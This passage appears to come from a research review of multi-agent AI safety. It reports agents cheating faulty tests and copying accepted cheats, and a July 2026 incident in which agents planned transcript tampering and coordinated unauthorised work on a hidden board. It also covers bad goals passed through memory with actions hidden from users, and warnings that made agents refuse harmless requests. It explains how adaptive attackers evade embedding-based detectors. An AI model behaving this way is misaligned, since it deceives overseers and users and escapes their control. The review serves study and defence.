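The agents, all running GPT-4.1-mini, had to arrange meetings. Planted agents kept telling the others that a certain colleague was away on a trip all week. The researchers tried six kinds of network. In a complete network every agent can talk to every other, in a star all messages go through one hub, and in a path the agents form a line. The other three were different types of random network.

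When each planted agent lied about a different colleague, belief in the lies often stayed low in the complete and star networks. Nakamura and colleagues think this happened because no two agents in these networks are more than two steps apart, so honest agents could check a claim with others nearby and reject it if the accounts disagreed. For example, an agent falsely said to be away can deny it. In a complete network it can tell everyone directly, but in a line of ten agents, a denial from one end has to pass through eight others to reach the far end.

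The result changed when all the planted agents told the same lie about the same colleague. In most of the networks, belief in the lie then rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars. There was now a single denial against several matching reports, and many models treat copies of a report as confirmation.

The separate lies did more damage to the schedule even though fewer agents believed them, perhaps because they disrupted more people's meetings. The share of agents that believe a claim therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does.

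The team ran each setting only five times and did not test whether belief would rise if cross-checking were blocked. But their explanation fits their other finding, that agents stopped believing such claims once they could see a record that nobody could alter. A star network is also vulnerable, because a dishonest hub could stop a denial from reaching anyone.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested how colluding agents could talk teammates out of the best tasks. They concluded that persuasion needs false claims that are hard to verify, and that bad advice presented as help was the most reliable tactic. Their averages support the second conclusion only weakly, because bad advice helped the coalition in five of the nine combinations of model and network, as often as false claims of authority did.

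### Two false beliefs on the message board

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 spread at least two false beliefs on their message board. One lasted for days, and the other disappeared almost immediately.

The first was that a scorer would read the agents' transcripts and disqualify flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts, but the belief kept agents from submitting flags they had calculated. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had reached this conclusion after reading the research paper on ExploitGym. It was also consistent with their instructions, since the agents had been told they would fail if they did not use the intended vulnerability.

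Agents called themselves "poisoned" after seeing a calculated flag. When the board's founder handed its work to PHASEONE[big], it stated as fact that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL". Wijk and colleagues estimate that projects to fool the imagined check made up most of the board's activity from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face began. At least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts.

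The agents had almost no way to find out that they were wrong. An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could not report whether it had passed. On July 11, one of the small programs that agents left behind revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but not what the scorer checked. The agent that deleted its own reporting program apparently relied on its calculated flag, which was enough to pass, but without the program the other agents learned nothing from the result.

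Agreement on the board was little evidence either, since most of the agents were copies of one model drawing on the same paper.

The second belief was about resets, in which some agents' computing environments crashed and restarted without warning. Agents on the board were interested in resets because a restart might load an easier version of the program they had to attack. At first, they blamed a shortage of memory, but that theory lost support when others reported resets with little memory in use. After a larger wave of resets on July 9, one agent decided that resets came at regular intervals, predicted the next one and told a team to prepare. The prediction was wrong, and other agents quickly said so.

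The forecast was easy to check because it gave a time, and any agent still running could see what happened and tell the others. To test the belief about the scorer, an agent had to end its own run, and the result went to OpenAI instead of the board. An agent that expected its flag to fail also had no reason to submit it early, which was the only test that could have refuted the belief.

The two beliefs also came from different sources. The first seemed to come from a research paper and the agents' own instructions, while the second was another agent's guess, which they may have been readier to doubt. The agents could refute wrong theories but still lacked a correct one, and the large waves of resets around midnight on July 11 surprised them.

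Correcting the agents' belief about the scorer would have given them much less reason to attack Hugging Face, but it would not have made them honest. They would have submitted their calculated flags and passed.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

The attack on Hugging Face could not show whether agents were following their peers or just using a good method, but controlled experiments can help to separate the two. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected. The instructions forbade such cheating in every experiment.

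When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each member's code, which labelled code that passed the tests as "accepted". In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

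Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the agents were not assigned at random to the two groups. A record with only honest work was more likely on problems where agents had little inclination to cheat in the first place. A later experiment controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

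| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat caused most of the increase. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

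#### Permission or method?

An accepted cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that the method is allowed. Agents often mentioned this apparent permission in their reasoning. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Because a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced it, Vaid also changed the label while keeping the cheat the same.

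When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the record also included a line about an audit that had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents are therefore more likely to cheat when cheating seems permitted, but they still learn how to cheat from rejected attempts.

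The identity of the cheater mattered less. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat as anonymous code, the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Telling them it came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. In another experiment, all 84 agents copied a cheat they believed was a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt. Agents also copied cheats written by other agents much more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 against 11 of 84).

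Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem were more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so little of the increase carried over through ordinary notes.

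#### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. Another 64 planted agents submitted honest code, leaving 191 free to choose. On the first of two problems, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

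The planted cheater can't have caused all of the cheating. Its six neighbours made up only about 3% of the 191 agents, so most of those that cheated in the first round had never seen its code. A follow-up experiment suggests that teammates' honest failures can also lead agents to cheat, even when nobody shows them how. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did after seeing an empty record.

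By the same arithmetic, at least 8% of agents without a cheating neighbour must have cheated in that first round. The 2% figure probably also averages over very different conditions. In the networks that worked on the second problem, no agent copied the planted cheater, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

These networks account for nearly half of the study's 20,111 agents, a total that counts each agent once per round. All the experiments used programming problems that agents could not pass honestly, so they provide little evidence of how often agents would copy a cheat when honest work could also succeed.

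#### When warnings worked

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. When the record had no labels, one warning cut cheating from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. In a test with larger teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them.

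Warnings were much less effective after the system had approved a cheat. With the same warning, 82% of agents cheated when the cheat was labeled "accepted", compared with 20% when it had no label. Where the warning appeared also mattered. A note in the record from an honest agent explaining why it had given up had almost no effect.

Vaid recommends running hidden tests before the system accepts any work, so that honest agents can raise the alarm first. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

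### Goals that pass through memory

Ordinary notes spread little cheating in Vaid's experiments, but an agent can also write notes to get a later agent to do something. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* with two agents that never ran at the same time. The first had a bad goal but lacked the tool or permission to carry it out. The second had ordinary instructions, an unrelated task and the access the first lacked, and it read the memory the first had left.

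In one of the 20 scenarios, the agents worked at a bank's fraud desk, and the file showed that the customer was innocent. Gemini 3.1 Pro normally cleared the customer. When it inherited notes from an agent with the bad goal, it froze the account and reported the customer for fraud in 7 of 8 runs.

In experiments by Das and colleagues, the second agent carried out the first agent's goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated that goal outright. The rate was 18% when the prompt described only the first agent's values and beliefs, without telling it to do anything wrong or pass anything on, and zero when the first agent had a normal prompt.

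The researchers used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour in each scenario, then measured how reliably the best ones worked. The figures are therefore not estimates of how often such goals would spread in practice. The experiments do show that an agent with normal instructions will often act on a bad note in its memory.

The second agent may not have truly adopted the goal. It attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs when there was an opportunity and in 32% when the situation was unsuitable, for example because it lacked permission or a detector was active. An agent that shared the goal would probably have waited for a better moment. However, in 53% of the runs in which it acted after the first agent had received an explicit goal, it did not tell the user what it had done.

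Some notes lasted a long time. In eight of the tests, unrelated sessions kept adding to the memory, and in five of these the note still worked almost as well after 100 sessions as at the start. Corrections could last too. In one test, an agent in the eleventh session recognised the note as hostile and wrote a warning beside it, and the harmful action stopped.

Notes with less obvious harm were harder to catch because they could pass for ordinary policies or lessons. When another model screened each note before it entered the memory, the share of runs that ended in the harmful action fell from 48% to 14% for plainly harmful goals, and from 68% to 40% for goals that were wrong only in context. Removing the memory tool worked better, cutting the success rate from 71% to 11% in tests on the same scenarios and models, but some agents then left the goal in ordinary files.

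Agents might also influence one another in ways that can't be read in their messages. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. For example, a model trained on lists of numbers from a model with a preference for owls developed the same preference. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker et al., 2026) studies whether something similar can happen between agents that only exchange messages. As *Mind Viruses* describes this work, an affected agent can shift the dispositions of others without either side detecting it. Screening messages for suspicious text would probably miss this kind of influence.

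### When checking is nobody's job

Mistakes can also survive in a team because each member leaves the checking to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running the same model. In one task, they had to write a program to decide whether hospital patients needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, but a missed case was fatal.

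The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. It could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal required at least 27 treatments. The average cost would then be at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445.

The budget covered only 14 treatments, enough for at most half of the sepsis patients, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

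Teams of agents made worse choices for patients than single agents did. Each team had a manager that split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmer agents, which could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent, so teams missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the older Opus 4.1 and for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so more capable models don't always make worse teams.

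Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in witnesses to emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's. They were partly following instructions, since each programmer was told to work on one part. One agent in the Hugging Face attack reasoned similarly when it decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

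Adding a group chat or several kinds of review, including reviews that asked specifically about safety, did not reliably help. The only change that worked reliably across models was having the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and making one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. The resulting programs were about as safe as those of single agents that had also been reminded about safety, so the improvement did not come merely from mentioning safety.

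No agent in these teams had to persuade or copy another. But the same weakness could let a false claim through if the first agent missed it and the others assumed that someone had already checked it.

### Why a warning stopped some ideas and not others

*Mind Viruses* concludes that self-spreading ideas are a real but currently limited risk. In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and one was instructed to spread an ideology by message. A belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones.

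In the chain experiments, adding a short warning paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop ideas that could get past it. Some warned agents persuaded the agent that was spreading the idea to delete it. The researchers also looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no sign that any had been very successful.

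In Vaid's experiments, cheating was much harder to stop than self-spreading ideas, even though every agent had an explicit rule against it. One likely reason is that the cheat solved the problem an agent was working on. A self-spreading idea requires an agent to do something unrelated to its task and then recruit others, which makes it easier to recognise. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused one such message because it looked like a computer worm. A cheat looks like ordinary code, and agents don't have to recruit others because the whole team can see it in the shared record.

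This may also explain why having a task made agents less susceptible in one setting and more susceptible in the other. Agents with programming tasks passed on fewer self-spreading ideas, mostly because they got distracted and forgot. In Vaid's experiments, the task itself gave agents a reason to look at the cheat.

Approval also matters, and the two studies' findings are largely consistent on this point. In Vaid's study, warnings worked until the system accepted a cheat. In *Mind Viruses*, no authority had endorsed the ideas, and the agents had the warning in their instructions before they met anyone.

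Trust in the source may explain why notes in memory were so effective in Das and colleagues' study. The chain experiments are consistent with this, as agents that saved an idea in the file that shaped their own instructions passed it on in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere.

The studies also used different models, which may explain some of the contrast between cheats and ideologies. For a fairer comparison, researchers would warn agents in their instructions that teammates may cheat and that the system may wrongly approve the cheating. Neither study tested such a warning.

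## Defences built into the network

A warning in an agent's instructions helps only if the agent acts on it. Operators can also change the network itself by controlling which agents can join, how agents combine the messages they receive and how far a message can travel. Engineers developed some of these measures decades ago for machines that follow fixed rules.

### Signed messages

On the box market, a rival could write to a food company's agent under a box maker's name and cancel a delivery. Digital signatures prevent this impersonation. The box maker's agent keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the text of each message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the text, and the check fails if someone has changed a word.

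A valid signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. If the box maker's agent signs a claim to have 50,000 boxes in stock, the buyer can later prove who made the claim, but the boxes may not exist. An honest agent that believes a false rumour can also pass it on with a valid signature.

OpenAI's agents invented their own signing scheme during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Any agent could post on their message board under any name. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent admitted at about 07:00 UTC on July 13 that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted action. An agent then posted a public key and a signed message announcing that future approvals would need a signature. Within about an hour, another agent had checked this signature and those on two later messages. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys,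 and the board held 429 signed messages.

However, nobody had verified the names. An agent claimed a name by posting a key under it, so a signature proved only that a message came from whoever had made that claim. An impostor that claimed a name first would have had valid signatures.

The agents also didn't always check signatures. One asked itself whether to verify a signature, noted whose it appeared to be, and apparently ran the script without verifying it. It then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation. Ordinary software can prevent this mistake by checking every signature and discarding messages that fail before an agent reads them. Checking takes little computation, but somebody has to issue the keys and replace stolen ones, and an attacker who takes over an agent can sign as that agent.

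Signatures can help a coalition as much as its victims. On this board, signatures made it easier for agents to coordinate work that OpenAI had not authorised. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the technique.

### Records of origin and limits on identities

A provenance record shows who first made a claim, when, on what evidence, and who has changed it since. It protects against double counting, because a buyer with five bad reports about a box maker can see that four repeat the first. It also preserves details that summaries drop. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a note that a user authorised one database deletion at a particular time. When another agent summarises the note, it may become a general statement that the user has permission to delete databases.

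Keeping such records makes messages longer and can reveal sources a company would rather keep private. The records also help only if agents use them, and it is unclear whether the smaller models in Metales and colleagues' tests did.

Neither signatures nor provenance records stop an attacker from opening a hundred accounts, each with its own valid key. Douceur showed that reliably preventing this takes a trusted authority that certifies identities. A company can easily certify its own agents by issuing each a key. An open market could tie accounts to registered companies or require a deposit. With a $500 deposit per account, the 41 accounts needed to outvote 40 honest buyers would tie up $20,500. The deposit would also discourage some small, honest firms, much as proof of personhood can exclude real people from social media.

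### The Byzantine generals

Even agents with certified identities can tell different things to different partners. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied this threat by imagining generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must meet two conditions:

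- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

Three generals cannot do this if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports being told to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Lieutenant 1 must therefore always follow the commander, and so must Lieutenant 2, by the same reasoning. A treacherous commander can then send one of them to attack and the other to retreat.

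The same limit applies to larger groups. If 3f generals could cope with f traitors, three generals could each play the parts of f of them. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the three could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. A group of n generals can therefore tolerate f traitors only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

With four generals, the loyal ones can agree on an order even if one general is a traitor. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant repeats it to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions they have. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal lieutenants still have two true copies each, so they follow the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they make the same choice.

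Each additional traitor requires another round of repetition. With the smallest possible groups, the method takes 9 messages for one traitor, 156 for two and 3,609 for three.

Signatures make the problem much easier, because a lieutenant can no longer alter an order when passing it on. Lamport and colleagues showed that with unforgeable messages, loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors. The same three researchers had found in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that 2f + 1 machines are enough with signatures, which is also the smallest group in which honest members outnumber f faulty ones.

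The theorem covers coalitions as well as isolated faults, since the traitors may coordinate however they like. But it guarantees only that loyal members agree, and they can agree on something false. It also assumes that a receiver knows who sent each message, which isn't true if agents can use fake identities. And the operator must know how many agents could fail at once. Without signed messages, a company with ten agents can tolerate three traitors, but if the agents are copies of one model, a document that misleads one may mislead all ten.

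### Getting language models to agree

Lamport and colleagues proved that a suitable procedure exists, but language models that are only asked to agree may not follow one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer tested this with groups of Qwen agents in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026). Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number.

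Even with no saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%, and groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Mentioning possible saboteurs in the prompt also lowered the larger model's success rate, from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents. The saboteurs rarely got the group to settle on a bad outcome, but they often kept it from finishing. The rules made this easier because two thirds of all the agents had to vote to stop, which with four saboteurs meant all eight honest agents. A stalled decision is usually safer than a wrong one, but stalling is enough for an attacker who only wants a food company to miss its delivery deadline.

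Ordinary software can provide part of the defence by removing extreme proposals before the agents see them. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) sorted the proposals sent to each agent and discarded the f highest and f lowest. Suppose seven agents estimate a delivery time as 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 30 and 30 days. The average is 11.6 days. With f = 2, only 4, 5 and 5 remain, and the average falls to 4.7 days.

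Anand and Pappas tested the filter on 15 honest copies of a small Llama model, with f set to 6 because an operator would rarely know the exact number of saboteurs. With four saboteurs, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs with the filter and in two of ten without it. Even with no saboteurs, they agreed in all ten runs with the filter and in only six without it. These saboteurs were easy to filter out because they were told to push the group towards extreme values and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler adversary could evade it.

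Sorting works for prices and dates, but not for explanations or plans. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent estimates how reliable its neighbours' answers are and filters them accordingly. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) uses separate evaluator agents to score the answers, so that the group doesn't depend on a leader that may be malicious. Both methods rely on the judgement of language models, which may make the same mistakes they are supposed to catch.

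### Voting when agents share mistakes

Taking a majority vote is a common protection against individual errors. If five agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

If they always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and four of the five agents are a waste of money. Most groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose that all the agents give the same answer to a share c of the questions and answer the rest independently. The majority is then wrong with probability

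0.2c + 0.058(1 − c),

or about 13% when c is one half. A very large group would get nearly all of the independent questions right, but its error rate would still be 10%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar floor from a different statistical model.

Using different models offers limited protection because they often make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the legal questions right, although the best single model got 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors were probably not the only cause, since the vote gave weak and strong models equal weight. An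 operator also needs some questions with known answers to tell which model is best.

Choosing models for their differences brings a small improvement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with other, equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, for example 9.0 instead of 9.9 per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On the difficult Humanity's Last Exam, wrong answers fell by 4.3 per 100, but correct ones also fell by 1.2, because the diverse groups left more questions unanswered. This is worthwhile if a person can deal with the undecided cases.

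Letting agents debate before they vote can correct mistakes, but it also makes their answers less independent, as Bertalanič and Fortuna found with their copies of Qwen. Attackers can also join the debate. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) had Llama agents exchange messages for several rounds and then vote on four-option questions. The groups got 65% right without attackers and 21% when attackers openly pushed a wrong answer. Guessing would average 25%. Recording each agent's answer before the debate would at least let the operator see what the discussion had changed.

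### Containing what gets through

Some false claims will get past any vote, so operators also need to limit how far those claims spread. A poisoned entry in a common knowledge base can affect every agent that relies on it. Giving each team of agents its own file is one way to confine the effect to that team, but it also keeps useful information from spreading, and somebody may have to make the same correction in several files.

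Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. OpenAI's agents needed to download packages from the shared store, but they did not need permission to create the folders that became their message board. Removing that permission would have closed the main board, though agents had also found other ways to communicate through the store.

However, dividing access among specialists can make harm harder to recognise. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to GPT-4o, either as a single agent or as a team of four specialists. In the star layout, a coordinator assigned each specialist its part. In the chain, each agent passed its output to the next, and in the mesh, all of them could talk directly. The table gives the share of harmful tasks completed.

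| Task | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a browser | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Writing code | 9% | 18% | 43% | 21% |
| Using a desktop computer | 5% | 9% | 16% | 14% |

No arrangement was safest in every setting. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the browser specialists in the star often complied because each saw only one step, such as a button to click, while every agent in the mesh could see the whole goal. The desktop figures are rough because there were only 44 tasks, so the gap between 5% and 9% is two tasks. The model also mattered. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks however the team divided the work.

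Sharing the full history of the work did not reliably help either. It cut harmful completions from 21% to 15% when agents in a mesh wrote code, but raised them from 18% to 24% in a star. These tests involved a malicious user, not a hijacked agent. Hagag and colleagues did not test a monitor that could see the whole task.

Limiting which agents can communicate with each other slows the spread of false claims. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 16% of cases when agents had about a tenth of the possible links, and in 48% when every agent could communicate with every other. But extra links carry denials as well as false claims, as in Nakamura and colleagues' scheduling experiment, so they can help when some agent has the correct information. With general-knowledge questions, no agent had that advantage.

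Quarantine removes infected agents or files from the network, which raises the recovery rate in the contagion models. But a clean-up must also close the route the problem spread through. After OpenAI wiped its package store and restarted its tests, agents were communicating through the store again within about 20 hours.

Rate limits protect against swarm attacks by capping how much each participant can do. The box maker's ordering system has room for 80 requests a second beyond those of real customers, so with a cap of 5 per account, an attacker needs 17 accounts to overload it. A cap per company is harder to get around, but may block a large buyer with an urgent order. Limits on messages also slow rumours, since halving the number of agents each believer tells halves the reproduction number.

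The most direct form of containment is to check claims before agents pass them on. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) combines an automatic check of each message with access rules based on each agent's trust level. This combination blocked an average of 94.8% of attacks and usually took less than a second, but it also wrongly flagged about 3.5% of harmless messages. At that rate, a series of ten checks would stop about 30% of harmless messages if the checks' errors were independent.

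A language model is also poor at catching mistakes that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models overrated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Checking with a source outside the group of agents, such as by calling the box maker's warehouse, avoids this problem but takes longer.

### Warnings and "vaccines"

Security measures can make agents refuse reasonable requests. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this effect using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents started work, one received a message designed to make the laboratory's robot mix dangerous chemicals and cause an explosion. The targeted agent was never the one that operated the robot, so the attack usually had to spread to succeed.

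The researchers tried two kinds of defence. The first was a set of instructions to beware of suspicious messages. The second, called "vaccines", gave agents false memories of receiving a malicious request, unrelated to chemicals, and refusing it. Each defence had a passive version and an active one, in which agents also tried to stop the spread, for example by alerting other agents. The researchers ran each condition 36 times with each of five OpenAI models. In a separate test, they measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests.

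| Defence | Runs that ended in an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 87% |
| Passive warning | 13% | 52% |
| Active warning | 12% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 17% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 10% | 88% |

The warnings worked about as well as the active vaccine, with differences within the margin of error. But only the warnings made agents much less cooperative. With one version of GPT-4o, both warnings prevented every explosion, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with the passive warning and 17% with the active one. Berdoz and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect when merely mentioning saboteurs made agreement less likely.

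The averages hide failures with some models. With GPT-3.5, warnings were followed by more explosions. GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half of the runs with or without the passive vaccine. All of these models are now old, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple attacks. Accepting odd requests is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because it doesn't show whether the team got its work done.

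Later defences let the cure spread by itself. *Cowpox* (2025) distributes samples that help agents recognise and resist an infection. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) describes such defences as introducing a "cure factor" that is more contagious than the attack. This could protect a large network without anyone treating each agent separately, but it depends on agents readily accepting what others send them, which the attack also exploits.

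### Finding the attacker in the message graph

Graph-based defences try to identify hijacked agents from what they write and whom they write to. The system turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. It then combines each agent's embeddings with those of the agents it communicates with and calculates how unusual the result is. If the result is suspicious, the system cuts the agent's links to the others. Unlike the probes for collusion, these defences don't need access to the models' internal activations.

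G-Safeguard (2025) learns from labelled examples of attacks. BlindGuard needs no such examples, and GUARDIAN also tracks how a conversation changes from round to round. The tests of these systems can be easier than real use. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), for example, the detectors always label the three most suspicious agents as attackers. A real operator doesn't know how many attackers there are, and in a group with none, this rule would cut off three honest agents.

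Zhang and colleagues argue that such detectors can seem more effective than they are because the attackers' messages in earlier tests were so different from honest ones. Suppose a detector gives every honest message a score of at least γ and blocks messages that score below zero. If the score can change by at most L for each unit of distance between embeddings, any message within γ/L of an honest one will get through. Training on obvious attacks can make this distance very large.

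They then tested attackers whose messages resembled honest ones. The table gives the percentage of general-knowledge questions that groups of Llama agents answered correctly.

| Defence | No attack | Obvious attackers | Attackers who adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 21 | 39 |
| G-Safeguard | 68 | 42 | 39 |
| GUARDIAN | 67 | 34 | 33 |
| Confidence check | 68 | 62 | 53 |

G-Safeguard gave almost no protection against attackers who adapted, and GUARDIAN made results worse. Detectors can do harm by removing honest agents and leaving the attacker in place. On logic puzzles, accuracy was 38% with no defence, 23% with G-Safeguard and 20% with GUARDIAN. Both systems helped in some cases. For example, G-Safeguard raised accuracy under attack from 81% to 89% when Qwen agents solved maths problems.

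The confidence check in the last row was the researchers' own alternative. It measures how uncertain a model was as it chose each word, then blocks or gives less weight to messages with low confidence. It has to act early because, once honest agents start repeating an attacker's claims, their messages become hard to tell apart from the attacker's.

The check also needs the probabilities a model assigned to its words, which a firm on the box market would not have for another firm's agents. The attackers had adapted to detectors based on embeddings but not to this check, so its advantage may shrink once they adapt to it. It would also miss confident mistakes, such as the one OpenAI's agents made when they told one another how their test would be scored.

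## Training, incentives and rules

Defences in the network limit what agents can do but don't change their reasons to collude. Developers can try to remove those reasons through training, and market operators can make collusion less profitable.

### Training agents to insist on evidence

In the game of mutual checking, agents learn to approve each other's unverified work because the feedback rewards it. The obvious fix is a heavy penalty for approving work that turns out to be faulty, but Luo and colleagues show why this is unreliable. Suppose that a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ. If a partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unseen still pays better than rejecting it unless

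λ ≥ (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

With p = 0.87, as in this game, λ must be more than 11. That minimum rises to 36 when p is 0.95 and 196 when p is 0.99, so a penalty large enough for today's agents will be too small once they improve.

PROVE, the training method that Luo and colleagues propose, rewards a verdict for the evidence behind it:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
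| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

An agent now does best by rejecting if it doesn't have the log, however good its partner is. It can earn a point if it has the log, so it also has a reason to obtain the log.

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. Pairs of copies played the same six-episode sequence of tasks four times. The method compared each step with the same step in the other three plays, then adjusted the model to make the better-scoring steps more likely. Over 12 rounds of training, the agents played 192 games. They saw the original feedback throughout, including the message that a rule-abiding rejection was wrong.

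Comparing single steps matters because many training methods give each play one overall score. A play with one unverified approval scores better than a play with two, so those methods would reinforce every step in the better play, including the unverified approval. PROVE also credits the steps that lead up to a verdict. For example, an agent's private reflection gets the same reward as the agent's next verdict.

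Steps that an agent spends on its own task earn a point if its answer is correct and lose one if it isn't. When the researchers left this part out, the model solved 81% of its tasks after four rounds, compared with 87% for the full method. It also colluded in 25% of episodes instead of 8%.

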